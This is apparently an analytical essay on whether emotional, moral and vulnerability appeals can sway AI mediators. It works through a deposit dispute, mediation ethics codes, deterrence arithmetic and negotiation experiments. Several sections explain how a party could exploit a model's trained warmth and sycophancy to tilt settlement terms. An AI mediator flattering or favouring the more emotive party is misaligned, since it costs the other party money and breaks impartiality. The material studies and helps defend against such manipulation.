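# Emotional, Moral and Vulnerability Appeals to AI Mediators

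## How an appeal could move an AI mediator

An AI mediator is a language model that helps two parties to a dispute reach their own agreement by relaying their messages, rewording them or proposing terms. The companies that build these models train them to respond with care to people who say they are distressed, ill or in danger. A party could try to use that training by writing about distress in the hope that the mediator will favour them.

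Suppose a tenant in England moves out and the landlord wants to keep £600 of her £1,000 deposit, £400 for a burnt carpet and £200 for cleaning. She offers £200. Neither disputes the inventory from the start of the tenancy, which lists the carpet as sound, or the check-out report, which lists the burn. Shelter, a housing charity, advises tenants that deposit schemes treat such documents as good evidence. They agree to try a text-based AI mediator before anything more formal. The landlord writes three sentences, about the burn, the quote for a new carpet and the state of the oven. The tenant writes that she has had panic attacks all week, that losing this money will ruin her, and that she cannot believe anyone would do this to another person.

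Her message is an appeal, meaning text that asks for favour through emotion, moral claim or stated vulnerability and adds no fact relevant to the merits, such as the age of the carpet or the price of cleaning. She may be sincere, but that doesn't settle how the mediator will respond, and the landlord could write a similar appeal about his mortgage arrears. The appeal's effect can be measured by comparing this dispute with a second version in which the tenant makes the same £200 offer in the landlord's flat tone. If the mediator steers the calm version to £400 for the landlord and the distressed version to £360, the appeal was worth £40 to her.

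### Helping, suggesting and deciding

A 2002 article by law professor John Lande, included in the US federal court training pack *Crowd Sourcing Mediator Ethics* (Eastern District of New York, 2017), defines a mediator as someone who helps the parties negotiate but has little or no authority to impose a decision if they fail to agree. Mediators do this in different ways. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk. In the deposit dispute, she would ask the landlord how old the carpet is, ask the tenant what seems fair, and restate each answer so that the other side can understand it. An evaluative mediator gives a view of the case or suggests terms. She might say that a carpet halfway through its life is worth half its price, so £400 in all would be about right.

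The contrast owes much to *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996), which offered a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose one. Riskin reworked the grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). In *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a 2021 post on a Wolters Kluwer blog, Lande objected that "facilitative" and "evaluative" mislead when people treat them as two models of mediation, one good and one bad.

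The objection has some merit for language models, which can switch between the two roles from one message to the next. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose up to three interventions for each of 50 invented disputes. It chose from a list of thirteen that Canada's Department of Justice publishes for mediators. The list includes telling the parties that their concerns are understood, narrowing the issues, helping parties judge their alternatives to settlement, and proposing solutions. It is therefore safer to look at what each message does than at which kind of mediator wrote it.

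An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, hears both sides and decides, and the parties have agreed beforehand to accept the result. English tenancy deposit schemes offer something close to this. Under the government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*, the service is free, landlord and tenant must both agree to use it, both supply evidence, and the decision is final. The Deposit Protection Service, one of the approved schemes, requires the landlord to prove the claim. The standard still leaves some room for judgment, since mydeposits' *Tenancy deposit disputes explained* describes it as what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, on the evidence. According to Shelter's *Disputes about return of tenancy deposits from protection schemes*, the money can go wholly to either party or be split between them. The parties may also agree on a split themselves, and Harriot (2019) reports in *Resolving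 tenancy deposit disputes* that early intervention had led many more of them to do so without adjudication.

AI tools now do many jobs that fall between these roles. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, describe tools that translate documents, help parties explore their options, and predict outcomes for judges and arbitrators, though most courts still avoid letting AI decide cases. They also see a move from simple, high-volume disputes towards sensitive and emotional ones, where systems need soft skills such as empathy. A language model that decides the dispute itself, as a judge or claims officer does, is an AI decision-maker. If an appeal sways an AI decision-maker, the result changes at once, but if it sways an AI mediator, either party can still refuse to settle.

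### What post-training brings to the table

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that point it can continue a letter from an angry tenant but has no settled way of answering one. Developers supply that in post-training, the stage in which they teach the model to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harm. Typically they show it examples of good replies. Then they have people, or other models working from written principles, compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A common method fits a score r to those choices, such that

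probability that the judge prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and then adjusts the model until its replies earn higher scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a reply that scores well above its rival nearly always wins. Nothing in the formula fixes what the score rewards. If judges prefer warm replies, the model drifts towards warmth.

The resulting helpfulness is a habit of working out what the writer wants and moving towards it. For messages that suggest danger, developers add examples and rules that teach the model to respond protectively, such as by softening its tone, referring the person to help, refusing a request or handing over to a human. The caring manner comes partly from the comparisons, since people tend to like replies that acknowledge their feelings before addressing the problem. Tan and colleagues noted that GPT-4o's messages often used phrases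 like "I completely understand". That phrase is fairly harmless with a single user, but when a mediator writes it to the tenant while the landlord is reading, it can look like agreement with the tenant's account.

As a known side effect, the same procedure can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear. This can happen because the model is trained on judges' choices, and judges sometimes prefer the reply that agrees with them. The tenant who writes that the landlord is cruel has made it fairly clear that she wants agreement, and a sycophantic mediator would tend to give it.

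A simpler reason for a model to respond to a party's words is that it has almost nothing else to go on in a text-based mediation. It computes each word of its reply from the whole conversation so far, so "panic" and "ruin" can change which words are likely to come next even when they have no bearing on the carpet. A human mediator can at least watch the tenant's face or phone her, but the model usually cannot check whether the panic attacks happened.

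This training makes a pull towards the distressed party plausible, but that isn't enough to predict settlements. A typical training conversation has one user, so a reply can take her side against an absent landlord without harming anyone present. In mediation, the landlord is a user too. A sycophantic model might flatter both of them and end up roughly in the middle, or it might side with whoever writes with more feeling. Post-training also teaches models to obey the service's operator, who can ask for neutrality. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, told the GPT-5 models that mediated their test disputes to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". Only tests can show how well such instructions counteract tendencies learned in training.

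### Evidence, accommodation and favour

Suppose the tenant also missed the mediator's deadline for both sides to send photographs. She writes, "I was in hospital that week, I can't manage these long sessions, and if I lose this money I'm finished."

The first clause is evidence. A hospital stay explains a missed deadline, and a mediator who ignored it would be treating her unfairly. It is a reason to look at the late photographs, though it doesn't change what they show. In the middle of the sentence she asks for a process accommodation, a change in how the mediator handles the dispute for one party without changing the terms. Examples include shorter sessions, breaks, plain language or a support person. Human mediators owe vulnerable parties this kind of care too. With "I'm finished" she presses for outcome favour, a shift in the proposed or decided terms that the merits do not justify. Only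 this last use is exploitation. The mediator cannot protect the landlord by disregarding the whole sentence, because the other two parts deserve an answer.

The line is harder to draw in mediation than in court, because mediators consider what parties need as well as what they can prove. If the tenant must pay a deposit on her next flat by Friday, the mediator can use that fact. The landlord might keep £420 in return for releasing the rest the same day, and both might prefer that to the landlord keeping £400 and releasing the rest in a month. Her urgency would then have led to a trade that leaves the landlord no worse off. The line is similarly hard to draw in the dispute that Hale and Gratch used, between a buyer and a seller of a basketball jersey, because the buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew. The nephew's illness has no bearing on whether the seller sent the right jersey, but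 it might explain why the buyer cares so much about the refund.

The landlord may also feel sorry for her and accept less. That is his choice, and people have long settled disputes that way. But the mediator is responsible for that outcome if it presses him to feel sorry or describes her distress in stronger terms than his costs.

Parties have long used mediation to gain an advantage, even with human mediators. Lande draws on Julie Macfarlane's interviews with forty litigators in Ontario, some of whom used mediation to run up an opponent's costs or gain leverage for later talks. One Toronto lawyer said he knew the language well enough to make "all the right noises" while intending never to settle. He tried to sound cooperative and the tenant would try to sound desperate, but both tactics depend on the mediator having to take people more or less at their word.

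### Where a tilt would show

A mediator who never names a figure can still favour one side. In the deposit dispute there are at least four places to look.

- Whose account the mediator summarises first. If the summary opens with the tenant's fear of ruin and then turns to the landlord's quote, the quote reads as the cause of the fear. The reverse order makes her message sound like a reaction to a bill.
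- Who gets the request to concede. Among the reasons to step in that Hale and Gratch gave their mediators is that one party is making unreasonable demands that the other cannot possibly meet. A tenant who writes that she has nothing left may turn an ordinary £600 claim into a demand of that sort, without any new fact about the flat.
- Which terms the mediator proposes, and on what ground. In one dispute from Tan and colleagues, A wants B to take down a photograph and B makes fun of A. A human annotator told B that keeping the picture up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different image, one they both found funny, so that A would not feel embarrassed. One message rests on a legal claim and the other on a feeling. Neither is proof of bias, but terms that rest on feelings give an appeal more to work on.
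- When the mediator steps in or pauses the session. Hale and Gratch had a small model rate from one to ten, as the dispute went on, whether to intervene, and any score above seven set a larger model to write a message. Hostile language was one of the listed reasons, so a party's tone could affect the timing. A break that comes right after the tenant's plea, before the landlord has replied, leaves her plea as the last word for as long as the break lasts. Delay can hurt her too, since a deposit scheme may limit the time for raising a dispute.

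A single transcript will rarely show whether an appeal moved the mediator, because even without one, somebody's account has to come first and somebody has to make a concession. Detecting a tilt requires a comparison with a calm version of the same dispute, preferably over many runs of both, since a model can give different answers to the same text.

### From the message to the money

The appeal earns the tenant her £40 only if four things happen in order: the model detects the appeal, its response changes, the change affects the terms, and the landlord's side doesn't offset it. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 24%. An experiment showing that a distressed message makes a model's reply warmer is evidence for only the first two steps.

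Noticing an emotional appeal is probably the easy part for an AI mediator, since models handle emotional language well, but a platform can change the message before the mediator sees it. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe an experimental system, LLMediator, that can reword inflammatory messages in a more neutral tone. If a separate program did the rewording and the mediator saw only the result, the mediator might miss much of the appeal. If one model does both jobs, it has already processed the original message before the other party reads the reworded version.

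The response can then change in ways that don't help the tenant. To protect her, the mediator might give her a helpline number or pass the case to a human who takes a week to reply. It might also treat the message as an attempt at pressure and become more guarded. Or it might write two kind sentences and still propose £400, which shows care in the process but leaves the terms unchanged. The third step happens only when the kindness affects the figure or which side the mediator asks to concede.

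The landlord's ability to refuse is the main limit on the fourth. Suppose both parties expect the deposit scheme to award him £400, and each would give up £50 to avoid the wait. He will accept £350 or more, and she will let him keep up to £450. A mediator swayed by an appeal can move the settlement within that range but not outside it, so a proposal of £360 may go through while one of £300 fails. But the range can also shift, because mediators ordinarily help parties judge their alternatives. If a softened account of the evidence persuades the landlord that an adjudicator would allow him only £330, his minimum drops to £280 and the £300 proposal succeeds. He might counter this by producing his invoices, taking advice or writing his own appeal. If an AI were adjudicating instead of mediating, he could still argue back before the ruling, but he could not refuse the figure.

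## What human mediation ethics says about vulnerable parties

Whether the tenant's £40 counts as a fault depends on what a mediator owes a distressed party. Human mediators have argued about that since at least the early 1980s. They disagree much more about how far to help someone who bargains from a weak position than about whether to change the figure because somebody is upset.

### What the codes require

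Mediators in the United States usually start from the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised in 2005 from a 1994 text. A 2026 seminar handout of the same title reprints them. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, but they warn that others may treat them as a standard of care. In the standards, "shall" means that a mediator must follow a practice, and "should" means that a mediator may depart from it only for very strong reasons.

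In these standards, self-determination means that the parties decide voluntarily and without pressure, making "free and informed choices" about both the process and the outcome. Under the standards, a mediator cannot personally guarantee this, but where appropriate she should tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals. She must not undermine self-determination to raise her settlement rate. Any platform that advertises how many disputes it settles has an incentive to do so.

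Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and the mediator must also avoid appearing partial. She should not favour or disfavour anyone because of personal characteristics, background, values or "performance at a mediation". The last of these is the most relevant to appeals. If a tenant pleads movingly and a landlord writes three curt sentences, neither should gain or lose by how they presented their case. The rule also protects the tenant, because a mediator who trusts her less for seeming dramatic is being partial too.

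Under a separate provision on capacity, if a party seems to have difficulty understanding or taking part in the process, the mediator should look into the circumstances and any adjustments that would let that party comprehend, participate and decide. The adjustments are meant to make the party able to negotiate, and nothing in the provision allows the mediator to improve the terms for someone who finds negotiating hard.

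A mediator who cannot stay impartial must withdraw. If she learns of domestic abuse between the parties, or believes that anyone's conduct, including her own, makes a proper mediation impossible, she must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation. She must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, so she may not favour the tenant by telling the landlord that his evidence is weaker than she believes it to be.

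The European Code of Conduct for Mediators, a voluntary code from 2004, is similar to the American Model Standards on impartiality but goes further on power and consent. It requires mediators to take possible imbalances of power into account when running the process, and the Model Standards have no equivalent clause. It also requires them to take all appropriate measures to ensure that consent is informed and that everyone understands the terms, while the Model Standards require them only to point the parties towards other advisers where appropriate. Under the European code, mediators may stop if a settlement looks illegal or unenforceable. Neither code lists a lawful but poor bargain, by itself, as a reason to stop.

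### Is the mediator answerable for the terms?

Two American professors argued about such bargains in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) examined disputes over the Snoqualmie river near Seattle, a Massachusetts power station's switch from oil to coal, and a water project near Denver. In each, the mediators' main aim was to find terms the negotiators would accept, and none seemed overly concerned about groups that were not in the talks. For example, the coal agreement might worsen acid rain across the Northeast, yet the public took no direct part in negotiating it.

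Susskind was also concerned about weak parties who take part in the mediation. A party with little leverage may sign an agreement because it realises that the alternative to a small gain is nothing. It then appears to consent, although the stronger side has largely dictated the result. He concluded that a mediator should probably refuse to enter a dispute where power is so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement is unlikely, and should probably withdraw if one participant wants terms that would be unjust to another. She may also have to build up a party's ability to negotiate. He accepted that this could make her seem less neutral and lose her some of the parties' trust.

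In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, a reply in the same volume, Stulberg argued that neutrality is what makes a mediator useful. People tell a neutral mediator their real priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and the splits within their own side, because she has no preferred outcome to advance with that information. In the deposit dispute, the landlord might privately admit that he would take £350, but he will keep that to himself if he thinks the mediator favours whoever is suffering more. Outcome favour can therefore hurt the tenant as well, because the two sides may miss a deal that both wanted.

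Stulberg also asked who had authorised the mediator to hold out for the right outcome. In his view, a mediator who takes on that responsibility turns mediation into something else, and people should use another procedure for any kind of dispute in which mediation cannot protect the public interest. McCrory (1981), in *Environmental Mediation*, likewise measured Susskind's proposal against characteristics common to all mediation, including neutrality.

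Stulberg's neutral mediator can still act as an "agent of reality," one of several roles he gives her, and tell a party candidly that its aim is out of reach. In his example, a union wants five more days of vacation. The mediator points out in private that 21 of its 33 members already have 33 days off in a work year of 240, and that the employer will hardly move on this point because it wants time back. She predicts what the employer will accept and suggests a trade, without calling the demand greedy or unfair.

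Stulberg and Susskind come closest to each other on unjust agreements. Both would let a mediator walk away from one, but they differ over how much she may steer the parties before that. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, Stulberg would have the mediator press them on whether it was lawful, whether the authorities would overturn it and whether it served their own interests. If they persisted, she could withdraw, though he classed that as a decision of conscience and not as part of her role.

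Susskind made his case only for environmental disputes. He noted that in labour mediation both sides take part, both fear a strike, and they will face each other again in a few years. Much of his argument does not apply to a deposit dispute, because both parties are present there too. But his worry about parties who sign because they would otherwise get nothing still applies, and Stulberg's reply is weakest on that point. Stulberg assumed that people negotiate because neither side can get its way alone, and that anyone can refuse. A tenant who needs the money by Friday for her next flat can refuse only by risking the flat, and the landlord faces no such risk.

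But even Susskind's view doesn't support the tenant's £40. His remedies are for unequal power and missing parties, and a message's tone is poor evidence of either. Tenants can write desperate or flat messages whether or not they have savings.

### Neutrality in practice

Other critics doubted that mediators achieve neutrality, whatever they intend. Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, made this argument about women in compulsory family mediation in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). As Pauli summarizes it in *Trina Grillo*, a woman ordered into mediation can be "good" (cooperative and calm) or "bad" (bitter and raging), and she loses her voice either way. Her anger may be her way of telling the mediator that something wrong happened. If the mediator treats it as an obstacle to a civil conversation, the negotiation ignores the wrong and the other side never has to answer for it. According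 to Tokarz, in *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation*, the article was influential while American courts were still expanding their use of mediation.

Grillo's argument is a reason not to handle appeals by stripping out the emotion. If the tenant is angry because the landlord entered her flat three times without notice, a mediator that filters out her anger may also filter out the three visits. Human mediators may now allow more emotion than Grillo observed. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators said they promoted free expression of emotion, though they may act differently in practice.

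Richard Delgado and colleagues had given a related warning in *Fairness and Formality* (1985). Drawing on social psychology, they argued that people act on prejudice more readily in private, unstructured settings. A courtroom's fixed roles, rules of evidence and public audience remind everyone of the equality they officially believe in, and an informal meeting lacks those reminders. On this view, informal procedures suit parties of similar power and status, while a poor or minority party may be safer in court. Defenders of modern arbitration reply that it may protect minority parties better than litigation does.

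Three decades of debate did not settle the question. Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, discusses two articles from 2017. In one, Nancy Welsh questioned whether mediation provides procedural justice amid inequality and prejudice. In the other, Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler asked whether alternative dispute resolution facilitates bias, and answered in their title that "we still don't know". Delgado's explanation also depends on how people behave in front of other people, so whether formality would restrain a language model in the same way needs to be tested.

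In *Practice and Paradox* (1991), Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued that neutrality requires mediators both to favour neither side and to draw each side out by supporting it in turn. Meeting the second requirement can mean breaking the first. Drawing on community mediation sessions, they also argued that the story told first tends to set the terms for what follows, so the second speaker spends her time answering it. One of the 21 professional mediators interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) said that the party who brought the complaint speaks first. A mediator who lets the landlord open the deposit dispute could therefore tilt the result towards him without feeling sympathy for anyone.

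In a 2010 article on implicit bias, Carol Izumi argued that mediators who sincerely mean to be fair can still treat people differently without noticing. She returned to the theme in *Implicit Bias and Prejudice in Mediation*, part of SMU Law Review's *ADR Symposium, Part 1 of 2* (2017). If she is right, a mediator's good intentions are weak evidence of impartiality, and so is an instruction to a model to be neutral. How a mediator treats comparable parties is better evidence. This is hard to collect from humans, because no mediator can hear the same case twice as if for the first time, but a tester can give a model the same dispute many times.

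### Screening and adjustments

Treating both parties even-handedly is not enough for some of them. Where domestic abuse is possible, mediators screen before the first session, typically by interviewing each party alone about violence, threats and whether they feel able to speak freely. Depending on the answers, a mediator may refuse the case, add safeguards such as separate rooms, or go ahead as usual. The mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed relied on such screening interviews partly to check for safety and readiness. Experts on domestic abuse also sat on the ABA & AFCC Task Force, a joint project of American lawyers' and family-court bodies that spent three years revising the model standards for family mediation.

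Screening has to happen in private because abuse may not show when both parties are present. StopVAW, a website on violence against women, explains that standard mediation assumes the parties have roughly equal power, full information about money, enough economic independence and the ability to protect their own interests. An abused woman may lack several of these. She may also look calm while she works out what could happen to her if she refuses her partner's demands.

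Opinions differ on whether domestic violence cases belong in mediation at all. Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, argued that mandatory mediation makes abuse a private matter again, leaves the imbalance of power in place and reduces the abuser's accountability. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) argued for letting victims use mediation, provided that mediators screen for violence, attend to power and use separate rooms if necessary. One victim told the writer that, ten years later, being cross-examined during her divorce was still the worst experience of her life. Graham (2010), in *Law Review Article*, describes an article by Mary Adkins, who wanted many states to re-examine their bans and restrictions on mediation in these cases. Letting a victim choose for herself, after proper screening, would meet a good part of both Krieger's objection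 to mandatory mediation and Adkins's objection to prohibiting it.

Disabled parties can have a legal right to changes in the mediation process. The tenant lives in England, where the Equality Act 2010 requires a business that serves the public to take reasonable steps when its usual way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage compared with others. The business may have to provide aids, such as information in another format, and it cannot charge the disabled person for them. The company that runs the AI mediator has this duty, and it must plan for disabled users before any of them asks.

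Distress alone does not trigger that duty. The Act defines disability as a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities, and "long-term" generally means twelve months or more. A week of panic attacks would not qualify, but a panic disorder that has limited the tenant's daily life for two years might, and she could then be entitled to longer deadlines or shorter sessions. The adjustment is meant to let her use the service about as easily as the landlord does, and does not entitle her to a larger share of the deposit.

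### A working test for the deposit dispute

Mediators widely accept process accommodations. The codes provide for them, and the Equality Act sometimes requires them. Even Stulberg, who insisted on neutrality, gave the example of a mediator who moves talks to a hotel after earlier meetings were held in one side's offices with demonstrators outside. Such a move can help put the participants on an equal footing. In the deposit dispute, the mediator would accept the tenant's late photographs, shorten the sessions and write in plain language. If the landlord needs extra time for his documents, he should get it too.

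An accommodation can still change the terms indirectly. Suppose the extra days let the tenant find a receipt for professional cleaning, and the landlord drops most of his £200 cleaning claim. That isn't outcome favour, because the receipt would have counted just as much if a calm tenant had produced it.

Mediators disagree more about balancing interventions, such as testing whether a party's position is realistic, explaining the rules to someone who doesn't know them, or suggesting that a party get legal advice. Thirteen of the 21 mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' study met parties separately to ask hard questions, such as whether a party could pay the sum under discussion. Some mediators who handled business and small-claims disputes were more directive because of their ties to courts, while divorce and workplace mediators generally left solutions to the parties.

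However, such help tends to favour whoever lacked it. Suppose the mediator asks the landlord how old the carpet is and explains that an adjudicator would probably allow half its price. He lowers his claim from £600 to £400. She then asks the tenant what the check-out report shows, and the tenant raises the offer from £200 to £400. Because the mediator has questioned both of them, they reach the figure that the evidence supports. If she questions only the landlord, because the tenant seems too fragile for hard questions, he still claims £400 but the tenant still offers £200. If they split the difference, the landlord gets £300. The mediator's gentleness towards the tenant has cost him £100, even though she never suggested that he take less out of pity.

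A reasonable rule is to ask both parties the hard questions, gently if necessary. The mediator may explain more to the party who knows less, if she would do the same for a first-time landlord facing an experienced tenant. Stulberg could accept this extra explanation because he counted education among a mediator's functions, and Susskind would probably want her to go further.

Neither the codes nor these writers defend changing the terms out of sympathy. If both parties have answered the questions and the evidence still supports £400, a mediator who proposes £360 because the tenant sounds desperate is responding to how the tenant presents herself. The landlord can still choose to offer £360, out of pity or to end the dispute.

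A tester therefore cannot conclude from the gap between £360 and £400 alone that the mediator was at fault. A new fact, a useful trade or the landlord's own generosity could also explain it. Keeping the facts and the parties' practical needs the same in both versions helps rule out the first two explanations, but not the landlord's generosity.

### When the coerced party makes no appeal

This test does badly when a party is too frightened to complain. Suppose the landlord has texted the tenant, outside the mediation, that he will turn up at her new address if she keeps arguing. He is polite on the platform. She writes that he can keep the full £600 and that she would like to finish today. An even-handed mediator sees two calm parties who agree, and records the deal. She has given up £200 more than the evidence supports because she is afraid, and nothing in the transcript looks unfair.

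Her message contains no appeal, so a mediator that responds mainly to displays of distress will overlook her, though it might be more sympathetic to a less frightened tenant who writes more vividly. Her £600 offer is a better clue, since it is £150 above the most that the tenant in the earlier example would let the landlord keep. A tenant who offers that much may not know how adjudication works, may value speed far more than most people, or may be under pressure.

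The mediator cannot tell which from the text, but she can ask in private before she records anything. She might check that the tenant knows adjudication is free, and then ask whether anything outside the mediation is affecting the tenant's decision. Under the Model Standards, she may not pass the answer on, even indirectly, without the tenant's consent.

If the tenant reveals the threat, the mediator should pause or end the mediation. Quietly steering the landlord down to £400 would not solve the problem, because he could use the same threat to get the rest back afterwards. But if the mediation ends, the tenant may have to go to court, because the deposit scheme can't adjudicate unless the landlord agrees. Without mediation, an abused spouse in a divorce may face the kind of cross-examination that the woman in Slate's article could not forget.

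The tenant may also answer that nothing is wrong. The mediator then has to choose between believing her, out of respect for self-determination, and refusing to record the deal, as Susskind might. Human mediators have no reliable way to make that choice, even though they can hear if her voice shakes. A text-only mediator cannot hear her voice or detect whether someone is standing behind her while she types.

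## When claiming distress pays

If the tenant expects to gain £40 by writing about panic attacks, she has a reason to write about them whether or not she has them. How strong that reason is depends on how hard the claim is to make and what happens if the mediator detects a lie.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and the receiver can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when nobody gains by lying. If the tenant says she prefers messages in the evening, the mediator can believe her. But a calm tenant would like an extra £40 as much as a distressed one, so both have a motive to mention panic attacks, and the mediator can't tell from the words alone which of them is writing.

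A costly signal is more informative because it is much harder to send when it is false. Suppose a doctor's letter costs £30. A tenant with a two-year panic disorder can get one with a phone call, while a tenant without the disorder would have to forge it or fool the doctor. The letter is convincing because of this difference in difficulty, not because of the £30. If the mediator instead charged everyone £30 to make a claim of distress worth £40, honest and dishonest tenants would both come out £10 ahead.

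An unverifiable claim of distress in a text channel is close to cheap talk, since it takes a minute to type and a chatbot can draft it. But it can weaken the claimant's bargaining position if the other side hears it. In the earlier example, the tenant would let the landlord keep up to £450, since avoiding the wait was worth £50 to her. If she tells him she is desperate for the money by Friday, he may guess that she would give up £150 to avoid the wait, and hold out for £550. She avoids that risk by telling only the mediator, which also leaves the landlord no chance to answer the claim.

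### How many claims would be genuine

Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputants are truly vulnerable and all of them say so. If 30% of the other 900 also claim to be vulnerable, they add 270 false claims, and only 100 of the 370 claims, or 27%, are genuine. If just 5% of the others do so, they add 45 false claims, and 69% of claims are genuine.

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how false claims can outnumber honest ones even with a modest amount of lying, because the honest group is small. The honest share of claims falls further if some vulnerable people keep quiet.

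| Share of the non-vulnerable who claim distress | Genuine claims, if all vulnerable people speak up | Genuine claims, if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 53% |
| 30% | 27% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

Cheap talk tends to lead to the outcome in the bottom row. If making a claim has no downside and always brings some gain, everyone has a reason to make it, so the claim carries no information.

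False claims first hurt the calm opponents. If the mediator moves the terms by £40 for each claim, these opponents lose £1,800 in total to the 45 false claims and £10,800 to the 270. If the platform then scales the £40 down to match the share of claims that are genuine, a truly distressed tenant would get about £28 when few people lie and £11 when many do. The additional false claims in other people's disputes would therefore cost her £17.

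She was never entitled to that money, since it was outcome favour. The mediator harms her more seriously if it discounts her request for more time, or a hint that someone is threatening her, in the same way.

### What it would take to deter a false claim

Suppose a believed claim is worth £100, and the mediator detects 10% of false claims and cancels the gain when it does. A liar keeps £100 nine times in ten, which is worth £90 on average. To outweigh that, a penalty that falls one time in ten must exceed £900. In general, if G is the gain, d the chance of detection and P the penalty, lying stops paying when

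P > G × (1 − d) / d.

For the tenant's £40, the penalty would have to exceed £360, most of the £400 that the evidence supports. A mediator cannot fine anyone. It can end the session or perhaps bar a user from the platform, but neither is likely to cost a one-time tenant £360.

Better detection would allow a much smaller penalty. At a 50% detection rate, £100 is enough to deter the false £100 claim. But the mediator must also avoid punishing honest people. With a £900 penalty, wrongly flagging 5% of genuine claimants halves the expected value of an honest claim, from £100 to £50. If the mediator flags 10% of honest and dishonest claimants alike, the penalty deters both groups equally. This is a real risk if the mediator has to judge claims by how convincing the writing is.

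Reducing what a party can gain by faking distress is easier than detecting the lie. If a claim of distress brings breaks, plain language and a private conversation but never a better settlement figure, most liars have nothing to gain and the mediator doesn't need to catch them. Extra time is a partial exception, because a party who would rather pay later can benefit from delay.

### What emotion wins from human opponents

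Experiments on people suggest that even a typed line of distress can win concessions. Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2006), in *Supplication and appeasement in conflict and negotiation*, had 84 students in Amsterdam sell a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer that was really a computer program. After three of the six rounds, some students read a message such as "This worries me quite a lot", along with the buyer's next planned offer. The offers were identical in every condition. By the last round, students demanded an average of 422 out of a possible 760 points from a worried buyer and 435 from a disappointed one, 12 to 14% less than the 492 they demanded from a buyer who expressed no emotion. Each group had only about fifteen students. Students conceded more to the worried and disappointed buyers despite forming a worse impression of them.

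In a second experiment, with 154 students, the effect depended on trust. Students who generally trusted other people demanded an average of 510 points from a disappointed buyer and 586 from one who professed guilt. Less trusting students demanded 531 and 537, which is no real difference. There was no neutral buyer for comparison, so disappointment may have lowered the trusting students' demands, or guilt may have raised them. The distrustful students were right to ignore the buyer's feelings, which were fake, but they would presumably have ignored a sincere buyer's too.

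Anger can win concessions too. In a 2004 experiment that van Kleef and colleagues summarise, participants conceded most to an angry opponent, less to an unemotional one and least to a happy one. The researchers propose that participants took anger as a sign that the opponent had little left to concede.

That finding comes from deal-making, where neither side has yet wronged the other. In disputes, anger more often provokes anger. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 role-played text disputes over the basketball jersey. Overall, 19% ended without agreement, compared with 33% in the quarter where participants reported the most frustration and 6% in the quarter where they reported the least. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. When sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger tended to fade and the two sides settled, but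 in the disputes that failed, sellers typically responded angrily. Participants rated the frustration afterwards, so the failure to agree may have caused some of it.

Real disputes show a similar pattern. Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, studied 355 eBay disputes that went to human mediators at the online service SquareTrade. They measured the share of angry words in each side's opening comments, before a mediator joined. Angry complaints tended to draw angry replies (a correlation of 0.49) and were slightly less likely to end in settlement (−0.11). But anger had no significant effect on settlement when the complaint was against someone with a poor eBay reputation. Friedman and colleagues call these people vulnerable because more bad feedback would hurt them, so the vulnerable party in this study is the target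 of the anger, not the person expressing it. Such people may also have settled because they knew they were partly to blame.

The eBay data record whether the parties settled but not on what terms, so they can't show that anger ever won anyone better terms. An angry opening looks unwise for the tenant. An AI mediator might make her anger less likely to prevent a deal by calming the landlord. Hale and Gratch found that their AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did.

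Sadness is closer to the appeal in the deposit dispute. In *Weep and get more* (2015), Sinaceur, Kopelman and colleagues ran three experiments on face-to-face negotiation. People conceded more to a sad negotiator only if they had a reason for concern. They had to see the sad person as weak, expect to deal with them again, regard the relationship as collaborative, or believe that blaming others was inappropriate. *Emotional Leadership Can Have a Silver Lining in Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that in the first experiment sad negotiators did better than neutral ones when their counterparts learned that the sad negotiators were in financial trouble and had no alternative deal, but not when they were in good financial health and had excellent alternatives. The advantage also faded when the negotiation was a one-off. These results suggest that the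 tenant's prospects with the landlord are mixed, because she seems to have little power but is moving out and accusing him of cruelty.

All of these experiments and records concern the effect on an opponent. An opponent bears the loss from his own concessions, so he has a reason to be sceptical, but a mediator who shades the terms gives away someone else's money. A language model that learned in post-training to answer distress warmly may also respond without the further reason for concern that Sinaceur's negotiators needed. Both points suggest that an appeal could work better on an AI mediator than on a landlord. However, an AI mediator, unlike a landlord, can be instructed by its operator to set terms on the evidence alone.

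### Who signals victimhood

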